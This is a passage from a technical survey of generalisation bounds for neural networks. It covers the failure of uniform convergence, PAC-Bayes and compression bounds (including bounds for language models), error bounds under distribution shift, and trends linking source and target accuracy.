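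(product of the layers' spectral norms) × (relative distance from the initial weights) / (margin × √n).

A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input, and the relative distance divides each layer's movement during training by its spectral norm. Nagarajan and Kolter found that the product of the norms grew in proportion to n, and that the distance before division grew at least like n^0.4. If the five layers shared the growth in the product equally, each spectral norm would grow like n^0.2, and dividing the distance by it would leave a relative distance that also grows like n^0.2. The whole expression would then grow like n^(1 + 0.2 − 0.5), or n^0.7, which is close to the measured rate.

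The norms plausibly grow because the network's weights must move further to reach the required margin on more examples. Measuring the distance from a better starting point does not seem to help, since two networks with the same initial weights but different training samples also ended up further apart as n grew. Choosing a larger margin in the formula did not remove the problem either. The bounds improved with larger training batches, so the growth rate depends on the training procedure.

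### Why uniform convergence can fail

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that uniform convergence itself can be the problem. In their main example, each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal coordinates equal 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are independent normal variables with a total variance of 32.

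The learner is a linear classifier trained from zero weights with one gradient step per example. Its signal weights become 2nu, and its noise weights become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. A prediction is correct when the label y times the score is positive. The table gives approximate values for 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates.

| Input | Signal part | Noise part | Total |
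|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 4 |
| Training example | 4 | +32 | 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier fits its training data perfectly and misclassifies about 4 in 100,000 new examples. But it misclassifies every training example when the sign of the noise is reversed, which causes uniform convergence to fail.

1. Normal noise is symmetric, so a reversed sample has the same distribution as an ordinary one.
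2. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ may ignore a share δ of all samples, but it has to ignore the same samples for every model.
3. If δ is at most 1/4, the bound must cover at least half of all samples together with their reversed versions. Some of these samples produce a model with a risk of at most ε that misclassifies the whole reversed sample.
4. That model's empirical risk on the reversed sample is 1. The gap between its risk and empirical risk is therefore at least 1 − ε, and a uniform bound cannot be lower than this gap.

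The theorem applies even if the class contains only models that the algorithm outputs, all of them with a risk of at most ε. Removing irrelevant models therefore cannot rescue the bound. (The bound of Koehler and colleagues for interpolators avoids the problem by covering only models with zero error on the sample at hand.)

The same effect appeared in an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the test error fell like n^(−0.5) between about 4,000 and 65,000 examples. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed the bad sample by moving each training point to the other sphere and flipping its label. The network misclassified all these points, even though they had the same distribution as the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale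 but has tiny irregularities around the training points. The irregularities hardly affect the risk, but a uniform bound has to account for them.

Their result concerns two-sided bounds, which also limit how far empirical risk can exceed risk, so it might not apply to a purely one-sided bound, though they argue that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes bounds, are in effect two-sided. Training with an explicit penalty on large weights might also restore uniform convergence. The theorem covers constructed examples, and the evidence for the ReLU network is experimental, so neither proves that uniform convergence fails for networks trained on real photographs.

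### Bounding a simpler model instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept these failures but show that uniform convergence can still form part of an explanation. They compare the learned model h with a surrogate, a related model that depends less on the details of the training data. The gap for h splits into three terms:

risk of h − empirical risk of h = (risk of h − risk of surrogate) + (risk of surrogate − empirical risk of surrogate) + (empirical risk of surrogate − empirical risk of h).

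Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term. The surrogate may fit the training data worse than h does, which makes the last term larger, but it can belong to a much simpler class.

One of their examples has inputs of 100 bits. An artificial learner answers correctly everywhere except on the exact opposites of its training inputs, with every bit flipped. With 1,000 examples its risk is at most 1,000/2¹⁰⁰, but it is wrong on every input in a sample made of the opposites, which makes any uniform bound useless, as in the previous example. The surrogate replaces the first k bits of each training input with random ones. Its average risk is the same, but it rarely errs on any particular opposite. The bound of Negrea and colleagues on the expected gap for the original learner is about 0.014 for k = 20 and 0.00001 for k = 30.

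For the smallest-norm interpolator in linear regression, their surrogate is the same method trained on noiseless labels. They prove that this surrogate satisfies uniform convergence under the known conditions for benign overfitting. (They first claimed slightly weaker conditions, but corrected this after another researcher found an error.) Nobody can train the surrogate on real data because the noise is unknown, so they can explain why the method works under the stated assumptions but give no number that a practitioner could compute.

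### What a tight bound has to assume

The theorem of Gastpar and colleagues described earlier covers any formula based only on the training set and the learned model. They also consider formulas that use a full description of the training algorithm. These face limits too, although the description can help a great deal. For instance, if the algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same model, then by Hoeffding's inequality the training error is an accurate estimate of the risk.

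For algorithms that learn well, however, they prove a trade-off between accuracy and tight bounds. One of their examples uses parity rules, which label an input by whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd. Any two different parity rules disagree on half of all inputs. Suppose the training set is too small to determine the true rule, so that two rules fit it, and the algorithm always returns the first. Its risk is 0 if the first rule is true and 1/2 if the second is. The data and the algorithm are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the risk is wrong by at least 1/4 in one of them. With 11 possible labels instead of two, the corresponding rules disagree on 10/11 of inputs, and the unavoidable error in the estimate is about 0.45.

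A bound that is reliably tight for an overparameterised model therefore needs an assumption about the data as well as the algorithm, for example that the rules the algorithm favours tend to be the true ones. Gastpar and colleagues recommend studying specific combinations of algorithm and distribution. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover. The theorems do not rule out a bound that happens to be tight for a particular network and dataset.

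### PAC-Bayes bounds and where the prior comes from

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a random choice of model. The learner fixes a prior distribution P over models before seeing the data, then uses the data to choose another distribution Q, called the posterior. It need not be the posterior of Bayesian statistics. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the standard theorem. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

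average risk under Q ≤ average empirical risk under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one model h from a countable class, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the theorem is nearly the same as the union bound with unequal weights.

For a network, P can be a normal distribution centred on the initial weights and Q one centred on the trained weights, both with standard deviation s. If training moved the weights by a distance of 20s, the divergence is 20²/2 = 200. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is then 0.10, however many weights the network has. A larger s reduces the divergence but adds more noise to the weights, which can raise the training error. The bound is therefore small only if the network stays accurate when noise is added to its weights.

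Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, added random noise to a network's weights and used gradient descent to balance the noisy network's training error against the divergence term in the bound. One of their networks had about 470,000 weights and learned to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9 using 55,000 images. The divergence was about 5,100, and the bound on the noisy network's error was 16.1%, compared with a measured error of 3.4%. The bound was loose but clearly non-vacuous, even though the network had more weights than training images. However, it applied to the noisy network, not the original one. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that modifying a network in ways like this may give better bounds because it suppresses tiny irregularities in the decision boundary.

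A prior centred on random initial weights is usually far from any good network. To get a better prior, researchers can train on part of the data, centre the prior on the resulting weights, and evaluate the bound on the rest. The theorem still holds because the prior does not depend on the remaining examples. Bazinet and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 photographs with ResNet18, a standard image network, using 60% or 70% of the training set for pretraining. The noisy network had an error bound of 14.0% and a measured error of 11.3%.

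The average divergence in this experiment was only 1.6, so the posterior had hardly moved from the pretrained network. Most of the learning happened before the data for the bound was used, and the bound was close to an ordinary test of the pretrained network. A data-dependent prior can therefore give a good certificate without explaining why training on the first part of the data worked.

### Compression bounds and the original network

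Compression bounds apply to a single network that fits into a short file. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, start from a prior that gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. If a model takes up C bits in a format fixed in advance, and the loss has a range of Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

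risk ≤ empirical risk + Δ·√( (C·ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The proof is a weighted union bound in which each additional bit roughly halves a model's allowed chance of failure. With 50,000 examples and right-or-wrong losses, a margin of 0.1 requires C to be at most about 1,400 bits, or less than 200 bytes. Networks usually have millions of weights, so the file can store only a short list of changes to a network that everyone already has. That starting network must not depend on the examples used in the bound.

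Bazinet and colleagues extended such bounds to the original, unmodified network. They first bound the error of a simpler surrogate, then estimate how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled images that neither used in training. If the original network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree, so

original network's risk ≤ surrogate's risk + rate of disagreement.

The next table gives their upper limits on the original network's error, which hold with 99% probability. The last row is a published bound that is based on the size of the weights and does not use a surrogate.

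| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error of the original network | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset and tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Bound from the size of the weights | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |

A weak surrogate's mistakes enter the final bound twice, through its own error and through its disagreement with the better network. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate had a measured error of about 15%, so it had to disagree with the better network on at least 9% of inputs. The best result came from testing the surrogate on ordinary held-out data rather than from a bound on training data.

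Disagreement is also useful for comparing two networks that are both too complex for any non-vacuous bound. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of two language models that classify product reviews. For some versions with 4 bits per weight, they could guarantee that rounding had changed the error by no more than about 2 percentage points.

### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual next token. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound above this level is vacuous. The loss has no upper limit, so researchers bound it by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing.

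*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated blocks of 1,024 tokens as the independent examples. The bound was 12.09 bits per token for a heavily compressed version of GPT-2 and a vacuous 65.37 for the original model. The compression damaged the model so much that it produced ungrammatical text, as Lotfi and colleagues point out.

Lotfi and colleagues instead count individual tokens, of which there are far more. Successive tokens are not independent, so they replace Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each token to depend on the ones before it. The resulting bound limits the average loss on new next tokens drawn after each passage in the training text, but does not cover passages absent from that text.

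When GPT-2's weights were only rounded, the new bound was 7.61 bits, and the model still wrote fluent text. The best bound for a Markov chain, a table of how often each token follows a given short sequence, was 10.5 bits, so the result reflects more than simple word statistics. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2, rounded to 2 bits per weight, the bound was 4.28 bits, compared with 14.97 for guessing. The upper bound on how often this model's first choice of token would be wrong was 47.6%.

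The 70-billion-parameter version had a higher bound, 6.14 bits, although larger models in this family fit the text better. Its compressed file is about ten times as large, which raises the square root in the compression formula from about 0.06 to 0.20 for 1.2 trillion tokens. This method therefore penalises larger models when the amount of text is fixed.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, consider models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so that the text grows along with the model. They also take the variation of the loss into account, much as Bernstein's inequality does. If c is the model's description length per training token, in units of ln 2 per bit, and V the number of possible tokens, their bound on the gap is approximately

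c·ln V + √(2c) + (variation of the loss)·√c + (loss from rounding the weights).

For a typical model with 3 bits per parameter, Finzi and colleagues estimate the four terms at about 1.2, 0.5, 0.03 and 0.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which add up to about 1.8. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8, compared with about 11 for guessing. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 to choosing among about 45. They note that the actual generalisation gap is extremely small when a model sees each text only a few times, so most of the 1.8 is slack.

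They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, leaving out the largest because it no longer worked after rounding. The bound improved with model size because the last two terms shrank. The first two terms, the largest, stayed the same at a fixed number of bits per parameter. As in the work of Lotfi and colleagues, the bound covers only new tokens that follow passages from the training data, and it applies to a rounded version of the model with smoothed predictions.

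For people who use language models, accuracy on a task is more informative than loss per token. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the accuracy of models after a common kind of further training, in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and worked in three stages:

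1. They trained a first version with a large number of adjustable weights.
2. They trained a second version to imitate it, using a very small number of adjustable weights.
3. They rounded those weights to five possible values.

The bound depends only on the size of the final update, so the first version could be arbitrarily complex. The final models kept 84–97% of the first version's accuracy. A language model's answers are partly random, so Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used to generate each answer as additional data. With 64 answers per question, the uncertainty from this randomness was negligible.

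The method was tested on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with about 440,000 to 2.5 million tasks in each area. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy of the final model and 9 to 51 points above that of the original Qwen model. These are among the tightest results for a large language model, but they concern a tiny update to an existing model. The theorem also requires the original model to be independent of the sampled tasks, which is difficult to verify for public datasets because they may have been in its pretraining data.

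Choosing a prompt is an even smaller change to a model, but a poor prior can still make the bound vacuous. If the prior gives equal probability to every 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000, the logarithm in the union bound is 216, and with 100 examples the margin is above 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses more informative priors. If the chosen prompt had a prior probability of e⁻⁴⁰, for example, the margin would be 0.46.

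### Comparison with a held-out test set

Hoeffding's inequality bounds a model's expected loss without a prior, compression or surrogate, provided the model was fixed before anyone saw the test data. With 10,000 labelled test examples, the one-sided margin at 99% confidence is 1.5 percentage points for right-or-wrong losses. The table adds this margin to the measured errors of several models. For GPT-2, it assumes the loss has a range of 20 bits, which gives a margin of 0.3 bits.

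| Work | Model that the bound covers | Measured error or loss | Published bound | Limit from 10,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Noisy MNIST network | 3.4% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Noisy CIFAR-10 network | 11.3% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Original CIFAR-10 network, PAC-Bayes surrogate | 5.8% | 28.1% | 7.4% |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | GPT-2 Small | 7.37 bits | 14.84 bits | 7.7 bits |

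The last row comes from Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*. Their bound depends on how many features a second network needs to describe GPT-2's internal activity. For Gemma-2B, a larger model from Google, the bound was 13.60 bits and the measured loss was 6.43. They calculate the bound on held-out data with both networks fixed, and they acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter result for the same model. They use the more complex bound to relate generalisation to the model's internal structure.

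Gastpar and colleagues similarly argue that a validation set measures performance after the fact but provides little insight into why a method works, whereas a good bound can predict behaviour under many conditions and help people design new methods. This is a strong reason to study bounds, but a bound far above the true error offers only limited support for any particular explanation.

Bounds computed on training data have the practical advantage that no labelled examples have to be set aside. This matters most when labels are scarce, but the margins are also widest then. Much of the advantage disappears when the prior needs its own share of the data, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Test-set results become too optimistic if people repeatedly use the test set to choose between models. When the number of candidates is known, the union bound can correct for this by widening the margin modestly.

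## Experiments that test bounds on shifted data

When the data shift, a test set from the source no longer bounds the target error, and labelled target data may not exist. Several groups have calculated bounds for shifted data and compared them with the measured target error. Some are non-vacuous, but each relies on knowledge or an assumption about the target that cannot be obtained from the labelled source data. A valid bound can also be a poor guide to which of two models is better.

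### Twenty-five published bounds

Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 published bounds that apply when only the source data have labels. None of the original papers calculated its whole bound. Some calculated one or more terms, but generally for simpler models than neural networks.

Of the 25 bounds, 22 contain a term that depends on target labels, usually the joint error or a variant of it. Many also contain a divergence that is intractable to compute for a neural network, as is the one in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

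That left three bounds, which assume covariate shift and overlap so that they don't need target labels. Two of them measure the size of the hypothesis class in a way that is also intractable for neural networks, so Breitholtz and Johansson replaced that measure with a PAC-Bayes term. For comparison, they added a fourth bound that requires target labels, and supplied the labels.

| Bound | How it accounts for the shift | What it needs from the target |
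|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted | Weights each loss by its density ratio and multiplies the sampling term by the largest ratio | Density ratios |
| Multiplicative | Multiplies both a source error term and the sampling term by the largest ratio | Unlabelled inputs and the largest ratio |
| Additive | Adds the change in how often two randomly drawn networks disagree, and a term for the change in their shared errors | Unlabelled inputs and labels |
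| MMD | Adds the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the two sets of inputs | Unlabelled inputs and an assumption about how the loss varies with the input |

### Two tasks with a known density ratio

In the first task, the networks had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in a mix of plain MNIST and MNIST-M, which blends the digits with patches of photographs. The source contained 11/12 of the plain zeros and 1/12 of the blended ones, and the blended share rose by 1/12 with each digit up to nine. The target received the remaining images. A blended zero was therefore 11 times as likely in the target as in the source, the largest density ratio in the task.

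In the second task, the networks had to recognise chest X-rays labelled "no finding" in the NIH and Stanford collections. The source consisted of the Stanford images and 20% of the NIH images, and the target was the other 80% of the NIH images. NIH images made up about 9% of the source and all of the target, so the largest density ratio was again about 11.

All four bounds were vacuous on both tasks when the prior used no data. With priors trained on part of the source data, they fell sharply and some became non-vacuous. The additive bound was the lowest overall, but it relied on target labels. The importance-weighted bound was only slightly higher and was the tightest that a practitioner could calculate, given the density ratios. The multiplicative bound was generally higher. For instance, if two randomly drawn networks both err on 5% of source images, multiplying by 11 already gives 55%.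 In the MMD bound, the distance between the raw images was the largest term early on, and training could not reduce it.

### How the density ratio magnifies the sampling term

The importance-weighted bound shows why the sampling term causes so much of the looseness. Let M be the largest density ratio, n the number of source examples not used for the prior P, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

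average target risk under Q ≤ (1/γ) · (average weighted empirical risk under Q) + M · (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)n).

The factor M appears because the underlying theorem requires losses between 0 and 1. Dividing the weighted losses by M brings them into that range, and multiplying by M at the end returns the risk to its original scale but also enlarges the sampling term.

The next table gives the bound for a weighted training error of 5%, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Each entry uses the best γ and leaves out the small amount that searching for it would add to the bound.

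| KL(Q‖P) | No shift (M = 1) | M = 11 | M = 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.29 | 2.3 | 360 |
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.062 | 0.45 |

A divergence of 5,000 is typical of the MNIST network that Dziugaite and Roy studied, whose prior used no data. Without shift, the bound is loose but informative. A density ratio of 11 makes it vacuous, even though the weighted training error is the same. A data-dependent prior can reduce the divergence to about 2, so the density ratio has little to magnify. The last column uses the density ratio for whole X-rays when moving from NIH to Mount Sinai, which is at least 1,800. At that ratio, even an excellent prior gives a limit nine times the weighted training error.

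Part of this magnification comes from the proof. In the digit task, the average density ratio over target inputs is only about 2.9 if all digits are equally common. The earlier Bernstein-type bound for a fixed model depends mainly on this average, so under that bound 50,000 source examples would be equivalent to about 17,000 target examples. A variance-sensitive PAC-Bayes bound might therefore be tighter on this task.

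The X-ray task offers no such gain, because every target image has the same ratio of about 11. Every Stanford image has a ratio of 0, so the weighted training error is the error on the NIH images in the source. There are about 22,400 of these, from the same collection as the target, and setting them aside as a test set would give a margin of 0.9 percentage points under Hoeffding's inequality. Someone facing this task in practice would therefore not need a shift bound, though the task is still a fair test of the formula.

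Breitholtz and Johansson deliberately chose favourable conditions, reasoning that a bound that fails there is unlikely to succeed elsewhere. They built overlap into both tasks and treated the density ratios as exact. With real images, one would have to estimate the ratios, and errors in those estimates would not show up in the formula. If the estimated ratios are all 20% too low, the weighted error is also 20% too low. Many standard benchmarks, such as those that train on photographs of house numbers and test on handwritten digits, have no overlap. As is usual with PAC-Bayes bounds, the guarantee applies only to a randomised network.

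### Bounding one classifier through disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, avoid density ratios by bounding the error of a single trained classifier h. If each input has one correct label, the true labelling is itself a classifier, and the risk of h is its rate of disagreement with that classifier. Therefore

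target risk of h = source risk of h + (target disagreement with the truth − source disagreement with the truth).

The bracket depends on unknown target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace the truth with a critic, a second classifier trained to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. They assume that the change in disagreement from source to target is at least as large for the critic as for the truth. With n_S source examples and n_T unlabelled target inputs that played no part in training, the bound is then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

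target risk ≤ source error + (target disagreement with the critic − source disagreement with the critic) + √( (n_S + 4n_T)·ln(1/δ) / (2n_S·n_T) ),

where the first three quantities on the right come from the samples.

The bound can be lower than the divergence bound because it covers only h rather than every pair of models in the class. The earlier cutoff rules illustrate this, with source inputs uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs uniform on [0.5, 1.5]. The values below assume unlimited data and the best critic among the cutoff rules. The source risk is zero in every row.

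| True cutoff | Learned cutoff | Divergence bound | Disagreement bound | Actual target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The assumption holds in this example because the true labelling is a cutoff rule and so is available as a critic. For image networks, Rosenfeld and Garg used linear critics that receive either the network's internal features or its logits (its output score for each class). The assumption then requires that some linear critic do at least as much damage as the true labelling, which need not be linear in these features. They argue this is plausible because nobody chooses the true labels to make h fail, and because earlier work found that simple functions of existing features stay accurate under large shifts.

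The assumption is nearly equivalent to the conclusion, as Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge. If the assumption fails, the bound fails too, unless the sampling margin covers the difference. But people can judge whether the assumption is plausible for a given network, which is harder for methods supported only by their success on past shifts.

The experiments test the bound on 11 image benchmarks with δ = 0.01. The table lists results separately for domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target inputs hard to tell apart in the network's features. "Gap" is the average distance between the predicted and actual target error in percentage points, and "held" is the share of cases in which the actual error was no higher than the prediction. The last row is an estimate based on the network's confidence, not a bound.

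| Method | Gap, other training | Held, other training | Gap, domain-adversarial | Held, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 9.4 | 75.0% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling margin | 8.3 | 75.6% | 6.4 | 41.7% |
| Confidence-based estimate | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 18.3% |

The sampling margin can make a bound hold even when its assumption fails, so the success rate of 98.9% is probably higher than the rate at which the assumption held. The margin is about 3 percentage points for 10,000 examples from each distribution, but 19 points for the smallest target samples, which had only 68 images.

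Rosenfeld and Garg expected the failures under domain-adversarial training. A critic whose disagreement with the network rises by Δ from source to target can be used to distinguish the two distributions with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2 on equal numbers of source and target samples. If training limits that accuracy to 55%, no critic can have a Δ above 0.10, even if the network's actual error has risen by far more.

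A small number of labelled target examples would do as well as the disagreement bound. At the same 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided margin of 15 percentage points with about 100 labelled target examples, and 28 points with about 30. The disagreement bound is mainly useful when even this many labels are unavailable, or when there are many targets to check.

Finding a good critic is a further difficulty, because a poor one makes the bound too low. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that Rosenfeld and Garg's training loss can lead to the wrong critic when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data. With ten classes, the critic that minimises this loss agrees with h on inputs that are between 0.56 and 1 times as likely under the source as under the target, whereas the best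 critic disagrees with h on them.

Marchant and colleagues proposed a loss without this flaw and repeated the experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model. Training with their loss gave the larger change in disagreement in almost 80% of cases, which makes the bound higher but more trustworthy. For small δ, both versions of the bound failed more often than the stated probability allows. Rosenfeld and Garg had not found these excess failures, but they had left domain-adversarial networks out of their check, which may explain part of the difference.

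The critic can also be too pessimistic, because it may disagree with h even where source and target inputs overlap and the source labels already show how well h does (*ODD*, 2025). *ODD* modifies the critic to agree with h more often in these regions, which tightened the bound on two-dimensional synthetic data.

### Selection bias in medical models

Hospital records cover only the people who reach the hospital, so a model trained on them may do worse in the wider population. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, bound the average loss in that population without full patient records from it. The bound requires individual data from that population for some of the variables that affect selection, such as age or income, and the mean and variance of the other candidate variables. Census data or national registries can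 often provide these.

Two assumptions replace the missing records. People with the same values of all the selection variables must have the same distribution of features and outcomes whether or not they are in the hospital data, and every kind of person in the population must have some chance of being in it. The bound is

target loss ≤ average over hospital patients of (density ratio of the observed selection variables) × φ × loss.

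The factor φ accounts for the selection variables that the target data lack. Suppose 10% of hospital patients of a certain age and income have a particular combination of features and outcome. If the share is 15% among the unemployed and 5% among the employed, φ is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 for that combination. The bound is cautious because it treats each combination as if everyone belonged to the group where it is most common, even though the same person cannot be both employed and unemployed.

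In one test, Liu and colleagues simulated selection from 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US health research programme. They studied 30 prediction tasks in which selection caused a clear rise in loss. The bound held in 97% of cases, compared with 82% for the next best method. It exceeded the true log loss by 0.06 on average and by 0.17 at the 95th percentile. (Always predicting a probability of 50% gives a log loss of 0.69.) The comparison somewhat favours the bound, because the other methods aim to estimate the loss, not exceed it. Very small shortfalls also counted as successes.

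Liu and colleagues then used records from one US hospital as the source and All of Us as the target. For predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound was close to the measured loss. This is better evidence than the simulation because nobody designed the selection, but it covers only two tasks. They also found that the method can underestimate the loss when selection is strong or the sample is small, because some kinds of patient are then missing from the source data. They focused on data with few, mostly categorical variables, so the results provide little evidence about images or text.

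### Disturbances in electricity forecasts

In *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026) studied a recurrent network, which updates an internal state as it reads a sequence. The network forecast a Californian building's electricity use for the next 24 hours from the previous 96 hours of readings. They bounded how much its mean squared error changes when a disturbance alters the readings.

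Their method approximates the network's internal updates by a linear system and calculates the largest factor by which that system can amplify a disturbance. This gives a limit b on how far the forecast errors can move. The mean squared error then changes by at most

2 × (average size of the original error) × b + b².

When the original error is 1 kW, a b of 0.1 kW allows a change of 0.21, and a b of 3 kW allows a change of 15.

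Disturbances of up to 2.55 kW per reading raised the typical forecast error by as much as 2.7 kW, and the measured change never exceeded the bound. The bound was tightest when every disturbance had the maximum size, and looser when sizes varied randomly up to that maximum. An alternative bound based on the Hellinger distance between source and target gave no limit for disturbances above about 0.35 kW.

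The calculation needs no target labels, but it does need limits on the size of the disturbance and on how far the true values can move. Termehchi and colleagues knew both limits because they generated the shifts themselves. A power company would have to guess them for a future heatwave or a change in how people use a building. The theorem also treats the linear approximation as exact, so the experiments support the bound for this network but do not guarantee it for the original nonlinear system.

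### Capping the error and ranking models

An upper bound on a model's error is valid if it lies above that error, but valid bounds can still rank models in the wrong order. For example, bounds of 30% for model A and 40% for model B are both valid if A errs on 25% of inputs and B on 5%, yet they rank A ahead of B. Bounds can also rank models perfectly while being too loose to be of much use. Adding 50 percentage points to every model's true error would produce such bounds.

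Breitholtz and Johansson tested whether their bounds could show when to stop training, but the bounds and the target error reached their minimums at different points. The KL term grows as training moves the network away from its prior, even while its predictions are improving. The shift terms do not help choose between networks, because the largest density ratio and the distance between raw images are the same for all of them. The bounds tended to be lower for the better of the three network designs, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider this inconclusive. When they gave one design larger X-ray images, its error seemed to fall, but the bound did not consistently fall with it.

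Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) ran a much larger study of ranking in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained about 12,000 image classifiers on three datasets whose images fall into several domains, such as digits rotated by different angles. Each classifier was trained on some domains and tested on others. For every dataset and choice of training domains, they tried 100 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size. They used half of the data from each test domain to calculate possible predictors of the error, and the other half to measure the error.

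Source accuracy was a useful guide to accuracy on an unseen domain, but networks with the same source accuracy could still differ substantially there. The terms in the divergence bound of Ben-David and colleagues had limited power to predict these differences. The joint error was mostly small, as the theory assumes, so the problem was that the bound was loose. Many networks did well on a new domain even though a classifier could easily tell its features from those of the source. For example, a network's features may record the angle of a digit while its final layer ignores that information, so the divergence is large but rotating the digits does not reduce accuracy.

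Vedantam and colleagues found better predictors that no theorem supports, including measures based on Fisher information, the uncertainty of the network's predictions, and the maximum mean discrepancy. These measures can help someone choose between networks when target labels are missing, but they do not bound the chosen network's error.

Using a bound to choose a model can make the bound less reliable. If someone trains many networks and keeps the one with the lowest disagreement bound, the choice favours networks for which the search found only a weak critic. Domain-adversarial training creates a similar problem by making a damaging critic harder to find. The union bound can correct for sampling error across the candidates, but not for a critic that understates the harm.

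## Observed accuracy of many models under real shifts

Researchers can measure the source and target accuracy of earlier models under the same shift and assume that the next model will follow the same pattern, instead of bounding its target error. On many image benchmarks, this predicts target accuracy to within a percentage point or two. On others, source accuracy predicts target accuracy poorly, or the models with the highest source accuracy have the lowest target accuracy.

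### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection of photographs. They followed the original procedures for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 the results lay close to the line

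new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%.

Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet, the corresponding gain was 1.11 points.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images for ImageNet, the models almost exactly regained their original accuracy. Sampling error is only about one percentage point for test sets of this size, which is too small to explain the drop. If the cause had been a decade of choosing models by their scores on the old test images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained more.

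### Fitting a trend and predicting a new model

A straight line in accuracy cannot hold at every accuracy level, since the line for CIFAR-10 predicts only 96.3% on the new images for a model that is perfect on the original test set. Researchers therefore usually apply the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy p with the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, so it stretches the scale near 100%. Predicting a new model's accuracy on the new images then takes four steps.

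1. Train many models on the source and measure the accuracy of each on labelled source and target test sets.
2. Apply the probit transform to both accuracies and fit a straight line.
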